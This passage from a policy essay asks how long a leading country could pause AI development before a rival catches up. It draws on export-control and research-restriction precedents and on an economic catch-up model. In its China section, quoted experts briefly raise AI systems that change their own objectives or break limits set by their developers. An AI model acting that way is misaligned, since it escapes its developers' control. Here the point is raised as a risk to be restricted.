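The top refining country's share fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia, where Lynas has its plant. The share could fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if every planned project opens on time. The 2025 controls can't have caused much of the decline so far, because refineries take years to build, and some of it is a delayed effect of the events of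 2010.

### Japan's chip chemicals

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each sale of three materials to South Korea. Two are used to make chips. Photoresists are light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, and very pure hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans the silicon. The third, fluorinated polyimide, goes into displays. Japan said South Korea's export controls were too lax. South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

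A licence could take 90 days, but Japan approved its first photoresist shipments in August, and the big Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix never had to stop production. The scare still led the Korean government to announce a programme to secure supplies of 100 materials, parts and machines. In January 2020 the government said that the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce liquid hydrogen fluoride of the highest purity. Another Korean company started making the gas that summer, and the American company DuPont said it would produce photoresist in South Korea.

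Such announcements describe what a factory can make, but trade figures show whether customers stopped buying from Japan. The trade figures match the announcements for hydrogen fluoride. South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, and Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 42 per cent in 2018 to 8 per cent in 2022. Japan's share of photoresist imports fell much less, from about 93 per cent in 2018 to about 77 per cent in 2022, so those figures do not match the announcements.

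Import shares leave out production in South Korea, so they understate localisation. They also record where a shipment came from rather than who owned the factory, so they overstate the shift away from Japanese companies. Some of the photoresist that replaced Japanese imports came from a Belgian plant controlled by JSR, a Japanese company, and another Japanese manufacturer, Tokyo Ohka, produces photoresist in South Korea. Japanese companies therefore lost less of the photoresist market than factories in Japan did. Korean hydrogen fluoride producers still depend on foreign supply, because most of the raw material they purify comes from China.

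The trade in hydrogen fluoride fell too abruptly for an earlier trend to explain. Korean companies could already make the acid at lower grades, but chipmakers had little reason to try a new source before the controls, because a trace of impurity can ruin a batch of chips and testing takes months. They acted so quickly partly because disruption to a trade worth less than $70 million a year could have held up chip production worth tens of billions.

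Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization, and by July Japan had put the country back on its list of trusted destinations. This made Japanese chemicals easier to buy but gave chipmakers no particular reason to drop Korean hydrogen fluoride that they had already tested and were using. The 2022 figures cannot prove that Japanese suppliers were permanently displaced, because the controls were still in force then, but hydrogen fluoride is a strong candidate. In photoresist, Japanese producers had kept so much of the market that they had little to win back.

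### American uranium enrichment

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from the natural 0.7 per cent to about 3 to 5 per cent. In the early 1970s nearly every reactor operator outside the communist world bought enrichment from the US government, which owned three plants built for its weapons programme.

Utilities were then ordering reactors so fast that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, had sold all the capacity it expected to have. The Nixon administration wanted private companies to build the next enrichment plant, but none had started. In 1973 the commission began requiring customers to commit about eight years ahead. In mid-1974 it stopped taking new orders and left some foreign customers with only conditional contracts. Deliveries under existing contracts continued.

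European governments were already building alternatives. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had signed the treaty behind their joint company, Urenco, in 1970. France and several partners founded Eurodif in 1973 and decided before the freeze to build a large plant. The Soviet Union had also begun enriching uranium for Western Europe. The freeze therefore sent customers to rivals that already existed, and those customers signed long contracts for plants that were years from full production.

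The American share of the market outside the communist countries fell to roughly half by the mid-1980s. The freeze was not the only cause. A 1978 law attached new conditions to American nuclear exports, the strong dollar of the early 1980s made American enrichment expensive, and European governments would have favoured their own plants anyway. Reactor cancellations also turned the shortage into a glut, and in 1985 the government stopped enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

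Old technology better explains what came next. The American plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of enrichment work, while a modern centrifuge, which spins the gas, uses about 50. At four cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each unit costs $96 with diffusion and $2 with a centrifuge.

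The US government knew this. It spent billions of dollars on a centrifuge plant in Ohio, then cancelled it in 1985 in favour of a laser process that was abandoned in 1999. Eurodif's plant in France also used diffusion, but France replaced it with centrifuges around 2011 and remains one of the main suppliers. The 1974 freeze did not prevent the United States from making the same switch.

Later, under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought reactor fuel diluted from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, with deliveries from 1995 to 2013. USEC, which had taken over the government's enrichment plants, resold the fuel, so it could serve customers while enriching less uranium itself. USEC had about 40 per cent of the world market in the 1990s. It closed its Ohio diffusion plant in 2001 and the last one, at Paducah in Kentucky, in 2013. The only large enrichment plant left in the country was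 Urenco's, in New Mexico.

So the freeze probably made the first loss faster and larger, but it explains little of the final one. Congress banned Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with waivers allowed through 2027, and provided about $2.7 billion to rebuild domestic capacity. The United States may well regain part of its position, though at a cost that earlier investment in centrifuges would have avoided.

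### Why only one supplier lost its place entirely

| | Rare earths, 2010 | Chip chemicals, 2019 | Enrichment, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did people expect it to last? | Unclear, as the quotas had no end date | Open-ended, though licences soon came through | Years, since no new American plant was under way |
| Did substitutes exist? | Few, so users cut consumption | Acid nearly ready; photoresist mostly Japanese | European plants on the way, some Soviet supply |
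| Did rivals sink costs? | Yes, and some then failed | Little for acid, much more for photoresist | Yes, with governments behind them |
| Whom did underlying costs favour? | China, strongly | Neither side clearly in acid; Japan in photoresist | The rivals, once they had centrifuges |
| Did people trust the supplier's return? | No, and 2025 bore them out | Partly, after 2023 | Not fully, especially after the 1978 law |

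Distrust explains why customers wanted a second source, but it was present in all three cases, so it cannot explain why they ended differently. How much customers bought from the second source depended mostly on its price and quality.

Suppose a company buys 100 units a year from a dominant supplier at a price of 1, and a second source charges 1.5. The company needs 30 units to keep its most important production going through an interruption. If it buys those 30 from the second source, its annual bill rises from 100 to 115. Moving the other 70 as well would raise the bill to 150 and protect only less important work. It therefore makes sense to move only 30 units, which leaves the dominant supplier with 70 per cent of the order even though the company no longer trusts it. Stockpiles and designs that use less of the material reduce the number of units it needs to move.

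Japan's behaviour after 2010 looks much like this. Customers are likely to diversify only partially whenever the first supplier remains clearly cheaper or better, and their use of other suppliers can stay at that level for decades. Even so, the first supplier loses leverage as well as sales, because a customer with a second source and a large stockpile is harder to threaten.

A dominant supplier loses its place when a rival can match it without permanent support. In hydrogen fluoride, Soulbrain could do so as soon as chipmakers agreed to test its acid, so a few months of slow licensing were enough to cost the dominant supplier its place. In enrichment, European governments supported their producers through the expensive early years, after which the Europeans had a much cheaper process, while the United States kept running plants designed in the 1940s and 1950s.

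## Restraint on research: stem cells, recombinant DNA and modified crops

Limits on research are the closest precedents for an AI pause. Unlike an embargo, which leaves the supplier's abilities intact, a limit on research means giving up the work and whatever the country's scientists would have learned from it.

The loss could be permanent because much of the work depends on researchers' own knowledge and manual skill. Scientists whose projects stop may move abroad or change fields, and students may choose a different career. A government can lift a ban quickly, but training people to do delicate laboratory work takes years. On the other hand, biologists publish most of what they find, so a team that has been idle can read about much of what it missed.

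### The American limit on stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Extracting the cells destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that keep renewing themselves. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded research. The limit lasted until March 2009.

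The federal government had never funded this research before, so in one sense the policy relaxed the rules. But the previous administration had been about to fund it on easier terms, and scientists in Britain, Israel and Singapore faced fewer restrictions. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved lines, which made those lines unsuitable for treating patients.

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers from November 1998 to the end of 2004 that used human embryonic stem cells. American teams fell behind after the policy took effect. Of the 108 later papers whose journals they compared, 53 came from entirely foreign teams, 32 from entirely American teams and 23 from mixed teams. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and Owen-Smith and McCormick called the gap "surmountable". They also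 warned that the field could become centred abroad and that scientists could move there as a result.

Their own figures showed little sign of an exodus. In 2003 and 2004, 74 institutions published their first paper in the field, and 32 of them (43 per cent) were American, close to the American share of all institutions in the field. The figures count institutions, not people, so they could miss scientists who left a laboratory that stayed open.

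### Stem cells compared with a field that had no limit

The American share might have fallen anyway as other countries invested more in science. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what would have happened without the limit by comparing stem cells with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields belonged to cell biology and took off in 1998 after American breakthroughs, and scientists thought them about equally important. Laboratories could not easily switch between them, so the limit on stem cells should not have affected RNA interference.

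Furman and colleagues took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted how many American and foreign papers cited them each year. A general spread of science to other countries would have lowered the American share in both fields, so a larger fall in stem cells points to American policy.

| Period | American follow-on research on stem cells, compared with the expected level |
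|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | no statistically clear gap |

The United States had therefore lost more than half of its expected output and recovered most of it within about six years. Citations to 16 early papers are an imperfect measure because they exclude any work that started from a completely new method. The 2007 result also does not prove a full recovery, because a moderate gap could have remained without being statistically significant.

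Scientists recovered while the limit was still in force by finding ways around it. Their recovery therefore doesn't show how quickly they would have recovered from a limit they could not get around.

### Who kept the research going

Rich universities recovered best. Furman and colleagues found that output at the top 25 American universities fell by about a third on average but had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. Output at other American institutions fell by 46 per cent and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Private funding for the whole field seems to have roughly matched federal funding.

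American scientists also worked with foreign colleagues who had easier access to new cell lines. Papers by these international teams fell below the expected level only in 2001. State governments helped later, but they cannot have started the recovery, because the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015).

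All of this took time and money. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, had to raise private funds and would have needed a separate laboratory with its own staff. "I'm limiting my effort in this field," he said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

A national AI pause would probably leave fewer ways around it than the stem cell limit did, because that limit restricted only public money. Private companies do most of the leading AI research, so a pause would have to apply to them directly.

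### Did the United States recover completely?

Researchers disagree about whether the limit reduced American research on human embryonic stem cells. Vakili and colleagues concluded that it had no significant effect on the total amount. They counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010. American authors contributed to 34 per cent of them, the same as their share in RNA interference and more than their 29 per cent share in other stem cell research over the same years. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found that the American contribution had not diminished. But DeRouen and colleagues (2012), in *The race is on*, found that American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010, and fell in the last year of that period.

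Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers that Vakili and colleagues found were published in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a deep slump in those years would barely change the American share of the total. Their result is compatible with the large early loss and good recovery that Furman and colleagues describe.

The limit did more lasting damage to the research it targeted. The American share of research on deriving new cell lines fell, while countries with looser rules did more of it. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them a real chance in the field. One would expect rivals to enter a field like this if they believed the leader would be away for some time.

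Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries with tighter rules, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, which produced 28 per cent of papers on other kinds of stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic ones. Scientists there had much less room to work around the rules, since the restrictions usually covered the research itself and not just its funding. Most of these rules stayed in place, so the gap shows how much ground countries lose while a restraint lasts, but it is little evidence of whether they can regain it afterwards.

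Japan still did well in the technology that came next. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and the method soon gave scientists worldwide an alternative to using embryos.

### Seven months without certain gene experiments

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off a few kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until an international conference could assess the dangers. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and decided that the work should resume under strict rules. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), scientists everywhere observed the seven-month pause.

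The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. The most dangerous permitted experiments required airlocks and protective clothing, and some had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could amend the rules as scientists learned more, and it relaxed them within a few years because no harm had appeared. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* concludes that the pause briefly slowed progress and that a standard set of rules then helped the research advance.

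American biotechnology grew quickly afterwards. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, opened in 1976, and entrepreneurs had started more than 80 such firms by the end of 1981. Private investment in the U.S. industry passed $1 billion in 1983. Congressional analysts still ranked the country first in 1991, according to Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology*.

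This is weak evidence about acting alone, because nobody kept working while the Americans stopped. Rival countries also adopted similar safety rules, and for several years those of Japan, the strongest challenger to the American lead, were stricter in one important respect. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), a Japanese company needed government permission to grow more than 20 litres of modified cells, an essential step towards selling a product, and only six companies had obtained it. American companies could do the same work after a review by their own safety committee.

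### One city that did act alone

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went further than the rest of the country in restricting recombinant DNA research. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this work, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council voted 5–4 to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It later extended the suspension by another three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. MIT had already built its facilities, and its scientists had to wait while competitors elsewhere carried on. In 1977 the city adopted the national rules as a local law and let the research resume, according to MIT News' *How to build a biotech renaissance*.

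Cambridge later became the world's biotechnology hub, according to GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). Its permanent law may have helped, because companies knew what the city would require of them. When Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, was planning to build there, The Harvard Crimson (1980) quoted praise for the "degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge". But MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports that other companies at first looked for places with looser rules, particularly in California.

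The universities probably mattered much more than the law. Their professors founded several of the early companies, and companies that wanted to be near the universities had few other places to go. The case still shows that a six-month unilateral pause need not drive an industry away, at least when the party that pauses has something its rivals can't easily copy.

### Europe's freeze on modified crops

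Europe had a strong early position in genetically modified crops. In 1983, scientists in Ghent, Belgium, were among the first to put foreign genes into plants. But the European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Several governments imposed this freeze informally, by declaring that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing ingredients.

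The freeze covered only the approval of products for sale, so companies could still apply to run field trials. Yet the number of new trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. Activists had destroyed some trials, which must have discouraged others, and companies also had little reason to test a crop they did not expect to be able to sell.

The research did not return when the freeze ended. The stricter rules that replaced it require extensive trials and risk studies, which typically take many years. Development often costs tens of millions of euros, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, and this effectively shuts out smaller companies. A company that completes the process still needs the support of governments that may oppose the crop for political reasons. The German company BASF waited more than a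 decade for permission to grow a modified potato, which it received in 2010. Two years later it moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing modified crops solely for the European market. In 2013 the American company Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe.

European farmers now grow only one modified crop, a maize approved just before the freeze. They plant roughly 50,000 hectares of it, almost all in Spain and Portugal, while farmers worldwide plant around 200 million hectares of modified crops.

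The freeze caused only part of that difference. Many European shoppers refused to buy modified food, and supermarkets took it off their shelves. European farmers also grow relatively little soybean or cotton, two of the main modified crops. Planting would have stayed low for years even if governments had approved every application. The rules probably did more harm to research than to planting, because companies could have developed crops in Europe and sold them elsewhere. BASF later chose to develop crops for those markets from North Carolina instead.

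European companies regained their position more easily than Europe itself did. In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto for about $63 billion and became the world's largest seed company. A company can regain market share through such an acquisition, but most of Monsanto's laboratories and trial fields stayed in the Americas.

### What the new rules on gene editing change

Gene editing can make small, precise changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the existing law on modified organisms. Rules written for an earlier technology therefore also restrained gene editing, whereas the American satellite controls did little to hold back Starlink.

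About ten edited plant varieties have been approved for sale in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines, according to Regnault-Roger and colleagues. They include a Japanese tomato meant to help control blood pressure and a Chinese wheat that tolerates mildew.

On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted separate rules for gene-edited plants, after more than eight years of negotiation according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). If a plant has only a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, regulators will check that it qualifies and then treat it like any other plant. Plants with more complex changes will still need a full risk assessment and authorisation. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot use the easier route, according to the Parliament's announcement in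 Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, which will be the summer of 2028 at the earliest.

The easier route could cover a large part of current research, because 92 per cent of reported edits are small changes that switch a gene off. It should also help smaller European breeders, who could not afford the old procedure. Europe will then provide the missing test of whether a region can recover a research position after more than twenty years of restraint. Other countries have a long head start, but Europe still has many plant scientists, and the editing tools are cheap and widely known.

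### Duration or expectation?

Duration alone does not determine how much harm a restraint does. The short pauses of the 1970s did little visible harm and the long European regime did a great deal, but the American stem cell limit lasted seven and a half years, two years longer than the European freeze, and American scientists recovered most of their lost output before the limit ended.

Expectations seem to explain more, since researchers and companies cut back before any rule stopped them. American stem cell research had already fallen by half in 2001, although Bush did not announce the limit until August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. In Europe, companies abandoned field trials that were still legal because they saw no prospect of sales.

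Companies sometimes accept rules they don't expect to end, provided they are confident of getting permission if they comply. Cambridge made its safety rules permanent, and companies still came because they had that confidence. BASF did not have it in Europe, even after the freeze ended.

The other funding and foreign partners that American scientists had found explain their recovery in stem cells better than expectations do. Scientists in 2004 could hope that the next president would lift the funding limit, but nobody knew when it would end. German law restricted the research itself, so donations could not have got around it.

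Duration and expectation are also not fully separate, since each year a restraint continues gives people more reason to doubt that it will end. BASF stayed through five years of the freeze and kept trying to win approval in Europe until 2012, eight years after the freeze formally ended.

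## How long a leader can pause before a rival catches up

A country that paused AI development would lose its lead only if rivals kept working and caught up before the pause ended. No country has tried this, so there is no historical record to study, as there is for the soybean embargo and the stem cell limit. The evidence consists of statements by Chinese officials and advisers, measurements of the American lead, and a recent economic model of how a follower catches up with a leader that stops.

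### China's answer

Two days after Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He wanted all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development", according to People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Qi quoted Chinese experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and the Americans refusing a moratorium shared the aim of containing China. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted others who urged cooperation on AI risks because even the winner of an AI race could not escape them. So the Chinese side is willing to discuss AI safety without agreeing to slow development.

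Chinese AI experts gave a more detailed answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the speed of development, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious, warning that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set for it.

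These advisers do not make policy, but they agree with the foreign ministry, and nearly three months of further debate had not softened the answer. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in his joint interview with Leicht, thinks that Beijing's reaction probably reflects geopolitics rather than "a permanent stance", and that it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Gao's exception leaves some room for that, because a system that changes its own objectives is close to what Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to prevent. But if Beijing changes its mind only after Chinese models become dangerous, that could be too late to help an American pause that starts now, so anyone planning such a pause should assume that China will carry on.

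A rival that keeps developing AI while the leader pauses may not be racing for the lead. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other industries. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AI with general human abilities.

### How far ahead is the United States?

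The most systematic estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into a single index of capability. For the best Chinese model at a given date, the lag is the number of months since an American model first scored as high. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

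Other measures give a smaller gap. China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, between one and seven weeks after three leading American models, and published benchmark scores about level with theirs. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an essay from August, argues that those scores are misleading. It cites the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long, which short benchmark questions could easily miss.

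All these estimates cover only released models. A laboratory may have a much better model in internal use, or may have rushed out its best one, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The lead also depends on how well laboratories protect their models from theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China could steal a model's parameters and close most of the gap overnight, and thinks computing power is America's more dependable advantage.

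In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the better question is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. Even a perfect measurement of today's lead would not tell a government how long it could pause, because the gap during a pause would also depend on where Chinese progress comes from. If Chinese laboratories make most of their progress by learning from American models, an American pause would slow them too.

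### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this idea into a model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The model divides a follower's progress into two parts. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion, which is learning from or copying the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month, because a follower that is far behind has much more to copy than one that is nearly level.

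If the gap is *G*, the follower therefore advances by *a* + δ*G* a month. Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀. At first the follower closes the gap quickly, but as the gap shrinks it has less to copy, and near the end it has to rely almost wholly on its own research. After *t* months the gap is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, *T*, which is how long the leader could stop before the follower drew level:

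*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* is what the follower gains from diffusion divided by what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If *u* is 4, the follower is gaining four times as much from the leader as from its own research.

The remaining step is to link *T* to the lead that people usually quote. The raw lead is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. A follower that has been keeping pace covers the gap at a speed of *a* + δ*G*₀, so the raw lead is *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves a formula with only *u* in it:

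*T*/raw lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

Gan's main case has a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12. The ratio is 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. Putting that into the formula for *T* gives a δ of about 0.13, so diffusion closes 13 per cent of the gap each month. If the gap at the halt is 100 points, the follower's progress looks like this:

| Months since the leader halted | Gap remaining | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
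|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

A leader that is six months ahead and pauses for six months is still ahead at the end, but only about 31 per cent of the gap is left. That is less than two months of progress at the leader's old speed, so the leader has lost about four months of its lead without being overtaken.

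### Where the twelve months come from

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption of the model. Gan took it, along with a raw lead of 4 to 8 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. Both numbers are that group's judgments. Gan then calculated how much of the follower's progress diffusion would have to supply for both to hold. The share is 94 per cent with a four-month lead, about 80 per cent with a six-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

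Nobody has measured how much foreign AI models depend on American ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a domestic slowdown to hold China back too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, makes a similar case for acting without a treaty, but describes the argument as speculation and calls for measuring each foreign model's dependence.

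Some evidence suggests that diffusion is large. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so much less computing power are unlikely to stay within months of the frontier without learning a lot from the leaders. Part of that learning is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported large distillation campaigns.

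But Chan told Congress that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and Chinese laboratories have published methods that American researchers recognise as real innovations. The Chinese laboratories have also had to use their chips more efficiently than American companies do, and they would keep that skill during an American pause.

Some of what China gets from America also works differently from Gan's diffusion. tilmanr and Schaeffer include smuggled chips and researchers who return home among the capabilities China derives from the United States. A smuggled chip does not become less useful as the gap closes, and it keeps powering Chinese research after American laboratories have stopped. In Gan's terms it therefore belongs in *a*, even though it came from America.

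### What if diffusion is weaker?

Weaker diffusion can lengthen or shorten the catch-up time, depending on why it is weaker.

If American laboratories improved their security enough to halve diffusion, and nothing else changed, the follower would progress more slowly. In the full version of Gan's model, in which research speeds up as computing power and capability grow, the follower would take 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

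Alternatively, diffusion may never have been as strong as Gan assumed. Chinese laboratories have kept within months of the frontier, so if they have copied less than people think, they must have done more research themselves. Unlike diffusion, a follower's own research does not fade as the gap closes. Gan replaces diffusion with the follower's own research while keeping the lead at six months and the starting speed unchanged. The catch-up time drops to 9.1 months when diffusion's share falls from 81 to 61 per cent, to 7.6 months at 41 per cent, and to 6.0 months, the same as the raw lead, with no diffusion.

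The uncertainty about the lead comes on top of this. Putting Epoch AI's smallest, average and largest leads into Gan's simple formula gives the following catch-up times after a complete halt:

| Raw lead | No diffusion | Diffusion supplies 40% | Diffusion supplies 60% | Diffusion supplies 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9 months | 11 months | 14 months |
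| 14 months | 14 months | 18 months | 21 months | 28 months |

The second premise, that rivals will close the gap before the restraint ends, is therefore false for a three-month pause throughout this range and true for a three-year pause. For a one-year pause, it depends on numbers that nobody knows well. A cautious government would plan with the raw lead and not count on any extra time from diffusion.

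The model also leaves out some ways of catching up. Stealing an AI model's parameters could close most of the gap in a day, and a leader that pauses gives thieves more time to try. Parrack thinks a slower pace would instead reduce this risk by giving laboratories time to improve their security, which is currently too weak to stop a determined state. In the model, diffusion also stops once the two sides are level, but a follower can use a borrowed idea to overtake the leader. Lawfare gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google published in 2017 and OpenAI used to take the lead.

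### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei has asked for a slowdown, which is much easier to sustain than a halt. If the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed *v*, the gap *G* grows by *v* each month and shrinks by *a* + δ*G*, so it settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, where the two are equal. When *v* is at least *a*, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes. When *v* is less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its final goal first.

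The threshold is low because a follower that draws close has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research. In the case with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, own research provides only about a fifth of the follower's original speed, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its own. Its safety margin would nearly vanish, though:

| Leader's speed, compared with before | What happens to a gap of 100 | Catch-up time once the gap has settled |
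|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Stays at 100 | 12 months |
| Half | Shrinks towards 37 | 6.8 months |
| A quarter | Shrinks towards 6 | 1.6 months |
| A tenth | Closes after about 16 months | None |

A leader that slows to a quarter of its old speed stays ahead, but could lose the lead if it misjudges its rival even once. At half speed, it has more than six months to notice a problem and speed up.

The full model gives a similar result for the period that worries Amodei most, when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. At full speed, the leader puts half of its computing power into research on new capabilities. If computing power grows equally fast on both sides, the leader can cut that share to about 0.86 per cent and never be overtaken. If it cuts the share to 0.5 per cent and puts a quarter of its computing power into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about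 20 months. The threshold is this low partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed, so a deep cut in computing power slows research by a smaller proportion.

The timing of a slowdown also affects how quickly a rival could catch up. One policy Gan tests is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the leader most at the end, when its models are most powerful. The leader stays ahead, but the catch-up time falls as low as 1.5 months. If the leader instead puts a steady 5 per cent of its computing power into capability research, the delay is spread more evenly and the catch-up time stays at or above 4.5 months. By comparison, the catch-up time in a full-speed race drops to 9.9 months at one point.

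### Why a frozen lead becomes less safe

If China did agree to pause, the gap between the two countries would stay fixed while both complied. But if China secretly resumed work, the United States would be pausing alone until it found out, and Gan calculates that it would have less and less time to find out.

Both countries would go on building data centres during a pause, so a secret project that began later would do research faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A project that began a year into the pause would start from the same capability as one that began on the first day, but its research would be twice as fast. If it began two years in, its research would be four times as fast.

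The simple formula approximates this effect. Doubling *a* halves *u*, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and doubling *a* again cuts it to about 5.1. The full model gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a secret project would be quick enough at the start of the pause, but more than a month too slow after a year.

Gan also estimates how long the two countries would find it worth paying for enough inspection to deter cheating. In the main example, that is just under 19 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. These estimates deserve less weight than the catch-up times because they depend on how much each government values survival and strategic control, and Gan says that no evidence guides the numbers chosen for these.

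A country acting alone with a six-month lead can safely pause for less time when its rival has more computing power. If the rival's computing power grows, a pause that would be safe this year might not be safe in two years, even if the measured lead is still six months.

### A year or two, or many years?

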